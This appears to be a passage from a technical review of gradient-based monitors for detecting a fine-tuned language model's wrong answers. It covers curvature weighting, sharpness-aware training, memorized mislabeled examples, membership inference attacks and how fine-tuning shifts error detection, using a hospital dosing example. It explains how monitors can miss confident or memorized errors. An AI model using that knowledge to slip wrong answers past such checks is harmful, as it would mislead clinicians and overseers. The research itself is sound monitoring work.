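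The same division raised the highest-probability score from 0.898 to 0.920, so most of the gain came from undoing the extreme confidence and little from curvature. On the 200-category ImageNet set, however, full division cut FOLD's AUROC from 0.878 to 0.622, because feature length itself helped to identify familiar images there.

Flatness also depends on how a network's weights are scaled across its layers. Dinh and colleagues showed this for networks with rectifier units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the gradient and the Hessian but none of the network's outputs.

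A simple example is a network with two parameters, a and b. Its score for input x is b × max(0, ax), and its predicted answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). With x = 1, both settings of a and b below give a score of 4 and a probability of 0.982.

| | a = 2, b = 2 | a = 20, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient against the model's own answer | (−0.036, −0.036) | (−0.004, −0.360) |
| Gradient norm | 0.051 | 0.360 |
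| Trace of the Hessian | 0.14 | 7.07 |

The two networks compute the same function, but the second has a gradient seven times as long and 50 times the curvature. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would flag this answer in only one of them.

In larger networks, rescaling can also change how answers rank by gradient norm. Suppose one answer's squared gradient norm is 5, with 4 from the first layer and 1 from the second, while another's is 4, with 1 from the first layer and 3 from the second. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's divides the first layer's contribution by four and multiplies the second's by four. The totals become 5 and 12.25, so the order reverses even though every prediction stays the same. An AUROC based on gradient norms can therefore change after fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

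### Weighting a gradient by curvature

The variance estimate gᵀΣg needs a description Σ of how uncertain the parameters are. The Laplace approximation takes it from the curvature of the training loss, using Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹. The damping constant λ keeps the inverse finite where the curvature is zero. Written along the eigenvectors, the score is

gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g = Σᵢ gᵢ² / (hᵢ + λ)

where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i and gᵢ is the gradient's component in that direction. If moving the parameters in some direction would sharply raise the training loss, the data has fixed their values in that direction. In a flat direction, many values would have fitted the data equally well, so a prediction that depends on that direction could easily have come out differently. Flat directions therefore count for more.

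This can partly offset shrinking gradients. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01. Question A has the gradient (0.4, 0.1) and question B has (0.1, 0.4). Fine-tuning then divides both gradients and both curvatures by ten. Using the same factor is realistic for a model that is already confident, because the gradient computed with its own answer as the target and the Fisher information both shrink roughly in proportion to the probability it gives to other answers.

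| Score | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Curvature-weighted, no damping | 1.16 | 16.01 | 0.12 | 1.60 |
| Curvature-weighted, damping of 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.46 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The squared norm falls 100-fold and doesn't distinguish A from B, while the undamped uncertainty score falls only tenfold and is still about 14 times as high for B as for A. The smaller drop might keep a threshold usable, but the ranking can improve only through the difference in directions, and only if wrong answers depend more on flat directions than right answers do.

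*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compensates more fully for the shrinkage from fine-tuning. It scores an input by combining the Fisher information at that input with a damped inverse of the Fisher information on the training set. If fine-tuning shrinks both by the same factor, the factor cancels, apart from the effect of damping. The score can still be low for a wrong answer if the model is more confident in it than in a typical training answer.

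*Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) differentiates the network's outputs instead of a loss. When those outputs are logits, the gradient contains no residual, so rising confidence doesn't automatically shrink it. The weighted score can even rise, because fine-tuning lowers the curvature it is divided by.

Miani and colleagues also consider a simpler weighting that ignores every direction with nonzero curvature and treats the rest equally. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), builds on this version and reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs for large models. This weighting depends only on which directions are flat, so a uniform fall in curvature can't compensate for a shorter gradient.

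### Why curvature weighting is hard to use

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Even keeping only its 100 sharpest directions means storing 100 numbers for every model parameter. Miani and colleagues compress those directions with random projections, so more of them fit in the same memory.

For fine-tuned language models, estimating curvature only for the small matrices that LoRA adds takes less computation. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that does this after fine-tuning. The method still needs two further approximations to fit in memory, and each use requires a backward pass through the model. It also assigns no uncertainty to the original parameters, so its estimates leave out uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining.

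Damping causes a different problem. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) approximates the damped inverse as

(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/λ)I − (1/λ²)H

If the curvature is far below λ, the score is essentially the squared gradient norm divided by λ. Grünefeld and colleagues give this as a reason to drop the curvature.

But the approximation holds only where the curvature is well below λ. In a direction with a curvature of 1 and a damping of 0.1, the correct weight is 0.91, while the formula gives −90. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) gives a more accurate description, in which the inverse nearly removes the parts of a gradient in directions where the curvature is much higher than λ and keeps the parts where it is much lower. Large models have few sharp directions, but if most of a question's gradient lies in them, the weighting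 still changes the question's score substantially.

Fine-tuning can increase the effect of damping, because it lowers the curvature while λ stays fixed. In the two-question example, a damping of 0.1 reduces B's score from six times A's to less than twice A's. A smaller λ would restore the difference, but it would also give more influence to the flattest directions, where curvature estimates are noisiest.

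Damping also brings back the rescaling problem. Without damping, rescaling the layers changes the gradient and the curvature by matching factors, which cancel in gᵀH⁻¹g. Adding the same λ in every direction prevents them from cancelling. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) notes that such changes of parameters affect both the Hessian and its usual approximation, and that this can make the Laplace approximation unstable.

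The uncertainty estimate also depends on which data are used to estimate curvature. Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, then estimated curvature from one group of topics at a time. They divided the resulting uncertainty by the uncertainty from curvature on all the posts, and scaled these ratios to average 1. When they estimated curvature from computing posts only, the ratio was 0.28 on computing posts and 1.88 on posts from the debate groups.

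A hospital that estimates curvature from its drug-dose data would therefore lower the uncertainty of all drug-dose answers, right and wrong. This shared reduction does not harm the ranking if the monitor scores only drug-dose questions. If it also scores other questions, a wrong dose may get a lower uncertainty score than a correct answer about something else.

### Sharpness-aware training

Some training methods are designed to reach flat minima. The best-known is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes two gradients per training step. The first gives the direction that raises the loss fastest, and SAM moves the parameters a fixed distance ρ in that direction. It computes the second gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. This favors solutions whose loss stays low even after a small parameter change chosen to raise it.

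Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give a reason to expect SAM to strengthen the signals in gradient-based monitors, rather than weaken them as it should if flatness simply meant smaller gradients. Under an assumption about the curvature along SAM's weight perturbation, they prove that the perturbation multiplies the true label's probability by at most e^(−ρ‖g‖/2). With ρ = 0.05 and a gradient norm of 2, a probability of 0.98 drops to 0.93 or less. They show that training on this lowered probability has an effect similar to rewarding entropy, so it limits extreme confidence, especially late in training.

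Their experiments support this. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SAM reduced this error from 9.7% to 1.8%. Temperature scaling, which divides all output scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, only reduced it to 3.7% for the model trained without SAM.

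For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, SAM cut calibration error from 5.8% to 3.2%. The AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 0.839 to 0.864, but for detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images it rose only from 0.623 to 0.633, well within the variation between runs.

SAM's benefits may not come from flatness, though. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image networks with and without several common methods for improving generalization. They ran each setup ten times, using the same starting parameters and data order across setups. Their measures of sharpness included the Fisher–Rao norm, which is designed not to change when layers are rescaled. These are their results for one network on CIFAR-10, where augmentation means randomly rotating and cropping the training images.

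| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Fisher–Rao norm (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 0.186 | 0.032 |
| With weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| With SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| With augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 3.940 |
| With augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 5.571 |

The plain network was the flattest and the worst calibrated, while the sharpest network was the best calibrated. This pattern didn't hold for SAM alone on TinyImageNet, a harder image set, where it reduced the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427 and still improved calibration.

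Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the sharper minima to the complexity of what the network has learned. In a separate test, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Sharpness rose as they moved the rings closer together, although every network still classified all the test points correctly.

Extreme confidence may explain much of the CIFAR-10 result. The plain network classified all its training images correctly, compared with about 98% for the network with augmentation and SAM. The Fisher–Rao norm, as computed in the paper, multiplies training gradients by parameters, so it approaches zero as the residuals do. If that explanation is right, the plain network looks flat because it has memorized its training set. Its flatness would then result from the same overconfidence that makes the gradient against its own answer small.

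Better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking, but *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that flat-minimum training also improves failure prediction, the task of telling a classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions. For unfamiliar images, this training raised the energy score's AUROC in five of six comparisons, by up to 0.086, and lowered it from 0.809 to 0.798 in the sixth.

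None of these results comes from a gradient-based monitor, and the main experiments all used image classifiers trained from scratch. They still suggest that if the hospital fine-tuned its model with SAM, the model would probably be less certain of its answers, so gradients against those answers would be longer. The monitor would catch more wrong doses at the same rate of false alarms only if the model became less certain mainly about the wrong ones.

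## Memorized examples: when a wrong answer produces almost no gradient

How certain a model is of its wrong answers, compared with its right ones, depends partly on where the errors come from. If the model memorizes a false answer from the fine-tuning set, it can be as certain of that answer as of a true one. A small gradient against the model's own answer shows that the model fits the answer well, and training fits true and false answers in the same way.

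### A mislabeled example during training

Suppose the right answer to one question in the hospital's fine-tuning set is 5 mg, but someone typed 10 mg. The table follows this question through training. The probabilities are invented, and other doses share the remainder. The second-to-last column gives the size of the residual against the training answer, which is the residual the model learns from. The last column gives its size against the model's own top answer, which a monitor can compute without an answer key.

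| Stage | 5 mg (right) | 10 mg (training answer) | Residual size, training answer | Residual size, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Early | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| Later | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memorized | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Early in training, the model learns the general pattern from the correct examples and still answers 5 mg, so the typing error produces a large training gradient. When the model switches to 10 mg, its confidence is low, and an alert from a monitor would be justified. After memorization, the residual size is 0.04, the same as for a correct answer with a probability of 0.98, so the monitor does not flag the wrong dose.

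Liu, Razavian and colleagues (*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, 2020) observed this sequence in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class even for many mislabeled images, then gradually switched to the wrong labels. They also proved that a simple linear classifier goes through the same stages when the data has nearly as many dimensions as examples. Early in training, its residuals shrink on correctly labeled examples and grow on mislabeled ones, but it eventually memorizes every wrong label.

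Mislabeled examples may keep relatively large gradients for a long time. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and found that these images contributed about as much gradient as the other 90%. They infer that a mislabeled image has a gradient roughly ten times as large as a correctly labeled one. The ratio is approximate because they measured each group's combined gradient, and gradients within a group can cancel. The imbalance lasted through all 50 epochs, well past the period when the network learned most of the wrong labels.

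If false answers produced gradients ten times larger than correct answers did, ranking by gradient size would still put the false answers higher, even if both gradients were too small for any ordinary threshold.

### How much of the ranking survives

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested such rankings on pretrained image classifiers that they fine-tuned for 40 epochs on data with known labeling errors. By the end, the networks predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels, so the gradient for a wrong label was almost always the one a monitor would compute from the model's own answer.

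The table gives results for one of their networks. AUROC here is the chance that a wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a right one. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The label-swap score is their own method.

| Labels | Share wrong | Loss, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 40 | Gradient norm, epoch 40 | Label-swap score, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.995 |
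| CIFAR-10, random errors | 58% | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.737 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 39% | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 41% | 0.932 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.912 |

Memorization weakened the gradient norm as a signal on images but did not destroy it, while on text it nearly did. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to classify text, for example by news topic. In the finished models, the gradient norm and the other simple scores had mean AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.58. These models chose from a short list of labels rather than writing free answers, but they are closer to the hospital's model than an image network is.

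The label-swap score works better because it discards the part of the gradient that memorization shrinks. For a label y with probability p, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(1 − p) ∇φ

where φ is the output score of y minus a weighted average of the other options' scores, with the weights held fixed. Fitting the label drives 1 − p toward zero. Li and colleagues take the absolute value of each gradient entry and divide by the sum of all of them, which cancels 1 − p and leaves only how the gradient is spread over the parameters.

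When a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the network's activations are typical of cats, but the error signal is typical of the label "dog". The resulting gradient's spread resembles neither the average for cats nor the average for dogs. If the label is changed to "cat", the spread matches that of other cat photographs. The method flags an example when its gradient fits the nearest other class better than its labeled class.

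Dividing gradients by their length worked much better when combined with taking absolute values. On the human errors in CIFAR-10, the two steps together had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.765 for dividing by length alone and 0.784 for taking absolute values alone. GradSafe and Grad Detect keep the signs when they compare gradients, so the label-swap score's success doesn't show that these monitors would catch memorized errors.

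The method would also be hard to apply to free-text answers, because it needs a fixed set of classes and labeled examples of each. Its mean AUROC on text was 0.723, and for one news-topic model it flagged only about 1% of the training examples when 37% had wrong labels. Errors between similar classes are the hardest to find, and a plausible wrong dose is more like one of these than like a random error. With photographs of 1,000 species, the method caught 97% of the labels moved to a random species but only 49% of those moved to a related one.

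Much of the lost information was available earlier in training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced TracIn, which can score a training example by adding up its squared gradient norms at several saved checkpoints. In Li and colleagues' tests on images, TracIn had a mean AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.830 for the finished model's gradient norm. On text, TracIn's mean AUROC was 0.760.

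### Which wrong answers a gradient norm can still catch

Most questions the hospital's staff ask will not be in the training set. On a new question, the model can be confidently wrong or hesitantly wrong. Here is an example of each, with a memorized false answer and two right answers for comparison:

| Answer | Probability | Residual size, own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer from the training set | 0.99 | 0.02 |
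| Memorized false answer | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Confident mistake on a new question | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Right answer to a new question | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Hesitant mistake on a new question | 0.45 | 1.10 |

A threshold of 0.5 catches only the hesitant mistake. Lowering it enough to catch the confident mistake would also flag the right answer to a new question, and catching the memorized false answer would require flagging almost everything. The gradient norm of a model's own answer should therefore catch hesitant mistakes, but it catches confident ones only if the model is even more confident when it is right.

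*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained a model on invented biographies, then tested it on people who weren't in the training data. The model predicted false details about them with high confidence, but was less confident than when it recalled details it had learned. The gradient norm could reflect this difference. But the study compared unknown people with known ones, so it shows that the model's confidence partly reflects familiarity. It doesn't show whether confidence separates right from wrong answers about equally familiar subjects.

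In other cases, the model is confident in its wrong answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found many false answers that a model repeated almost word for word, with high confidence in each token. Semantic entropy misses these because the sampled answers all agree, and a gradient computed against the same answer would be small too. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model so that its answers vary more when it is wrong, which lowers its confidence in some of its mistakes. Fine-tuning can therefore make errors easier to detect if it is designed to do so.

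New mistakes can also appear when every training answer is correct. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece. The model then made errors about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece did not cause such errors, which suggests that the fact about Bergadena interfered with stored facts about similar things. By analogy, teaching the hospital's model about a new drug might disturb what it knew about drugs with similar names. Cleaning the training data would remove the typing error in the earlier example, but it would not prevent this kind of mistake.

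### Can gradient norms recognize training examples?

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training set. It can test the third premise, that gradients are small for new in-domain inputs as well as for training examples. If the premise holds, gradient norms should be a poor way to distinguish the two.

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, ran this test on nine image classifiers, using seven gradient measures from Oberdiek and colleagues, including the norm. They gave the attacker full access to the network and, for up to 80% of the images, revealed whether each was in the training data. For images the network classified correctly, the true label is also the network's own answer, so the gradients for those images are own-answer gradients.

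On eight of the nine networks, the attack was right 49% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it mistook 16% to 43% of new images for training images. On the ninth, which was trained on CIFAR-100, it was right 70% of the time and mistook 8% of new images for training images. That network classified 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 83% of new ones.

Rezaei and Liu concluded that image classifiers behave much the same on training images and new ones, and that the clearest difference is between images they classify correctly and images they misclassify. They doubted many earlier reports of successful attacks that identify training images, because those reports left out false alarms. In one of their examples, when training images outnumbered new ones five to one, 87% of the images an attack flagged were training images, but only 21% were when the ratio was reversed.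 They declined to extend their conclusion to generative models, which can memorize training examples outright.

The reported confidence figures are encouraging for monitors. One network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with an average confidence of 99.97%. On new images, its average confidence was 98.8% when it was right and 82.8% when it was wrong. The corresponding residual sizes, measured against the network's own answer, are 0.0006 on training images, 0.025 on new images it got right and 0.34 on new images it got wrong. So even though the network fit the training set perfectly, its average residual was about 14 times as large for new mistakes as for new correct answers. Confidence varied widely among the mistakes, though, so some must have looked as safe as correct answers.

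### Membership in fine-tuned language models

Language models fine-tuned on small datasets retain more distinct traces of individual examples. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes a case much like the hospital's. Lu, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two epochs on medical questions and answers, then briefly trained it further on a mixture of 1,000 examples it had already seen and 1,000 new ones. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 on the examples it had seen and 0.368 on the new ones, so the model had more left to learn from the new ones.

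A small training step on one example lowers its loss by about η‖g‖². If that held for the extra training, gradients on new examples would be about 1.7 times as long as those on members. This estimate is crude because the extra training used both groups together and took more than one step. It also applies to gradients computed against the reference answers, which a monitor doesn't have.

The gap between training members and new text is much larger at some tokens than at others. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) introduces EZ-MIA, an attack that uses only error positions, where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is not the true token. At each of these positions, EZ-MIA compares the true token's log-probability before and after fine-tuning. It then divides the sum of the increases by the sum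 of the decreases. Changes of +0.5, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 give a score of 0.9/0.1, or 9, which suggests a training member.

On GPT-2, fully fine-tuned for three epochs on Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA identified 66.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of new texts. An attack that used only the loss identified 4.1%. Error positions are informative because training adjusts predictions most where the residual is large, and it does this directly only for texts in the training set. At error positions, fine-tuning raised the true token's rank 69% of the time in members and 52% in new texts. At other positions, the figures were 32% and 28%.

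A monitor that uses the model's own answer as its target can't use this signal. If the model always writes its most probable token, its top prediction matches the target at every position, so there are no error positions.

The amount of memorization also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. On news articles, at the same 1% false-positive rate, EZ-MIA found 82.6% of the members when GPT-2 was fully fine-tuned but 1.5% when it was trained with LoRA. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. The hospital's model would probably memorize fewer typing errors with LoRA. However, Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA setup and did not test false answers.

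*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) shows how much these attacks depend on having the model from before fine-tuning. The study used LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens in any order instead of predicting the next one. For each of six kinds of text, the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA on 1,000 documents. Their attack hides the 64 tokens expected to be hardest for the original model to restore, then measures how much better the fine-tuned model restores them. Its mean AUROC for telling fine-tuning documents from new ones was 0.902. A version that used only the fine-tuned model reached 0.609, and the plain loss scored between 0.51 and 0.59.

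A low loss can occur because the text is memorized or because it is easy to predict, so the version without the original model ignores tokens with a probability above 0.99, which the context alone may determine. An own-answer gradient norm can also be small for two reasons: the model knows the subject, or it has memorized a mistake. Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint may help separate these cases.

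These results are only indirect evidence about gradient-based monitors, because most of the attacks use losses or probabilities rather than gradients. For example, the attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the losses of two models over short stretches of text.

*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) takes one gradient step that raises the loss on an example, then measures how far the model's internal states and output scores move. The step is proportional to the gradient, so well-fitted examples should cause less movement. The abstract reports less movement for training examples (members) than for non-members, but the introduction reports more. Some of the non-members are questions paired with false answers, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize false statements rather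 than statements the model hasn't seen.

A more basic limit is that recognizing training examples is a different task from recognizing errors. Membership attacks start from a complete text, including the true continuation, while a monitor has only a question and the model's own answer. Even a perfect membership detector would give every new question the same score, so its AUROC for detecting wrong answers to those questions would be 0.5. It would correctly identify the memorized 10 mg answer as a training example without showing that the dose is wrong.

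## What supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining do to error detection

Researchers have tested whether fine-tuning hides a model's errors by running the same detector before and after fine-tuning, on new questions from the same domain. These tests used detectors based on output probabilities, repeated sampling or hidden states. Many of the detectors improved, which contradicts the general claim that in-domain fine-tuning destroys signs of error, but some got worse, depending on the task and the training data. No published study appears to have tested a gradient-based monitor this way.

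### Errors that became easier to find

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the hospital's situation. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B) separately on each of three sets of factual questions. TriviaQA and NQ-Open test answering from memory, and SQuAD tests finding the answer in a passage. They used LoRA, two of its variants (DoRA and PiSSA), and full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 99 of 100 sampled answers.

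None of the seven detectors tested uses gradients. Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and degree of uncertainty draw ten answers to each question and measure how well the answers agree. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer, and perplexity adjusts it for length. Mean token entropy averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens, and predictive entropy averages the negative log-probability of the response.

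Accuracy changed little. With the low-rank methods (LoRA and its variants), it rose by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points on NQ-Open, 2.6 to 6.1 on TriviaQA and 0.1 to 1.6 on SQuAD. The AUROC of most detectors changed much more. The table gives the change in hundredths, as a range over the nine combinations of model and question set. The low-rank column averages the three low-rank methods.

| Detector | Low-rank fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
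|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | +0.9 to +10.4 | +5.4 to +14.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT | +1.9 to +14.2 | +2.5 to +16.4 |
| Degree of uncertainty | 0.0 to +11.7 | +0.8 to +14.6 |
| Sequence probability | +1.3 to +11.2 | +4.5 to +12.8 |
| Perplexity | +0.9 to +10.0 | +0.4 to +11.1 |
| Mean token entropy | −3.9 to +8.7 | −3.5 to +10.6 |
| Predictive entropy | −5.0 to +5.4 | −1.1 to +8.7 |

LoRA raised the AUROC of sequence probability from 0.76 to 0.87 for Mistral on TriviaQA, for example. The largest gains in answer agreement came on SQuAD, where fewer than 10% of the answers were wrong, so those figures are based on at most 200 errors per model.

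Hu and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers a model gave with above-median confidence. For Llama on NQ-Open, using sequence probability, this share was 34.7% before fine-tuning and up to 5 points lower afterwards. They recomputed the median for each model, so the drop shows that confidence ranked the answers better, but not that a threshold chosen before fine-tuning would still work.

### Why those detectors improved

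Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to a more uniform answer format. An untuned model might answer one question with "5 mg" and another with "The usual starting dose is 5 mg, taken twice a day". Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so if each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35. The detector rates the longer answer as less reliable, although every token in both answers had the same probability. Fine-tuning on short answers removes much of this noise.

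The detectors' results partly fit this explanation. If uneven length had been the problem, perplexity should gain less than sequence probability, because it already adjusts for length. It did gain less on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, for all three models and with both low-rank and full fine-tuning. On SQuAD, however, perplexity usually gained more, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Hu and colleagues put several examples of short answers in the original Llama model's prompt to separate the effect of format from the effect of changing the parameters. The table compares this prompting with LoRA. Spread is the standard deviation of answer length.

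| Question set | Version of Llama | Mean length in tokens | Spread | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Original | 11.9 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| NQ-Open | With examples in the prompt | 10.9 | 9.0 | 0.68 |
| NQ-Open | LoRA | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | With examples in the prompt | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | LoRA | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.85 |
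| SQuAD | Original | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | With examples in the prompt | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| SQuAD | LoRA | 6.0 | 2.9 | 0.81 |

Detection improved only where the spread fell. Hu and colleagues conclude that variability matters and average length does not, but the control supports the claim about variability better than the claim about length. On NQ-Open, the examples shortened the average answer by only 8%, compared with 56% for LoRA, so the prompt did not produce the uniformly short answers needed to test the effect of length. On SQuAD, the examples shortened answers a lot, but the spread also fell.

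The spread is also an indirect measure, because it describes how length varies over the whole test set, while semantic entropy compares several answers to the same question. Hu and colleagues call the spread a proxy and do not claim that fine-tuning made the models more aware of their own uncertainty.

Their results for hidden states support that caution. They trained a new linear probe for each fine-tuned model. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's hidden states whether its answer is right. On NQ-Open, the probe's AUROC fell for all three models with all three low-rank methods. On TriviaQA it rose, though by only about 0.001 for Mistral, and on SQuAD whether it rose or fell depended on the model.

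The contrast is clearest for Mistral on NQ-Open. After fine-tuning, the hidden-state probe's score for detecting errors fell from 0.77 to about 0.73, while sequence probability's rose from 0.68 to between 0.78 and 0.79, overtaking it.

### How much of this carries over to gradients

These results bear on the fifth premise, that a smaller signal separates right answers from wrong ones less well. For one-token answers, the size of the residual, computed against the model's own answer, ranks answers exactly as their probability does. If fine-tuning raises the AUROC of that probability from 0.76 to 0.87, the AUROC of the residual size rises by the same amount, even if every residual shrinks.

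The link is looser for longer answers, because token gradients can reinforce or cancel one another. A monitor that sums the loss over all tokens might benefit from more uniform answer lengths, much as sequence probability does, though one that averages the loss per token would probably benefit less.

A parameter gradient also depends on features and sensitivities tied to the hidden states, where the probe results were mixed. A monitor that uses a fixed reply as its target, such as Grad Detect, does not use the probability of the model's answer, so better ranking by that probability is little evidence of how well the monitor works.

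The training in this experiment was also light. Hu and colleagues trained for one epoch, and their appendix lists 2,500 training examples. At 64 examples per batch, that is about 40 updates. The experiment did not test training for many epochs, as in the longest runs by Kopiczko and colleagues, where the worry about vanishing gradients is strongest.

### Other tasks and longer training

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers more kinds of task and up to ten epochs of fine-tuning. It compares 12 confidence scores, none of them based on gradients, before and after fine-tuning. The six models range from the small BART Base to Qwen 2.5 14B, and the tasks are English–Afrikaans translation, SQuAD, and GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The paper evaluates each score by its prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the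 least confident ones are discarded. A ratio of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means a random one.

The paper reports that this ratio got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104, and concludes that the direction of change is unpredictable. This count is probably misleading, because some scores rise with confidence and others with uncertainty. A better ranking raises the ratio for the first kind and lowers it for the second. For BART on translation, the ratio rose by 0.209 for average token log-probability and fell by 0.208 for token entropy. Both changes mean the ranking improved, but the paper appears to count the fall as a deterioration.

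Average token log-probability avoids this problem because it always rises with confidence. Its ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were on GSM8K, with drops of 0.26 to 0.47. But *Confident in a Confidence Score* warns that an untuned model's output may not be an attempt at the task, in which case its confidence means little. From the end of the first epoch to the end of training, the score's ranking on GSM8K did not worsen for any of the six models.

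A decline on SQuAD is harder to dismiss. The same score's ratio for Llama 3.1 8B fell by 0.115 between the first epoch and the end of training. Over that period, 51% of the answers gained confidence while their quality fell, and only 12% lost confidence while their quality rose. The largest change in the ratio between consecutive epochs was a fall of 0.29, so a test on one checkpoint may not apply to the next.

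A further test used TruthfulQA, with separate questions for training and testing. The AUROC of average token probability for finding correct answers rose for four models and fell for two. The larger fall, for Qwen 2.5 14B, was from 0.687 to 0.553. Individual results are uncertain because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and the experiment used a filtered portion of them.

On SQuAD and GSM8K, models tended to be slightly more confident when a test example resembled a training example, a weak but statistically significant association. This helps explain how confidence could spread to new questions. Resemblance is a poor guide to correctness in a domain like drug dosing, where a question about a child may differ by one word from a training question about an adult and need a different answer.

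### Confidence that rises after accuracy levels off

A model's prior knowledge affects how its confidence changes during fine-tuning. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sampled the model several times on each training question to see whether it could already answer it. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized sets of multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, varying the proportion of questions the model already knew. They measured accuracy, confidence and calibration, but not gradients.

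When the model already knew the answers to the training questions, its accuracy on test questions leveled off after about 200 steps, while its confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together when it didn't know the answers. Once a model picks the right answer, training can still lower the loss by raising that answer's probability, which also makes the model more confident on new questions, including some it gets wrong.

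After training on known questions, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong predictions, so the average residual size against the model's own answer was below 0.30 for both groups. At step 600, the AUROC of confidence was 0.77 after training on known questions, still well above chance, and 0.85 after training on unknown ones. Wang, Shi and colleagues report these figures when discussing unfamiliar inputs, but the comparison shows the same compression that would weaken a gradient computed against the model's own answer.

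If the hospital's model can already give most of the doses in its fine-tuning set correctly, training on them will teach it the hospital's format but also make it more confident across the whole domain. Mixing even a small share of questions a model could already answer into a set it couldn't answer made calibration worse. Removing such questions is not a dependable fix, because deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on one question set and worsened it on another.

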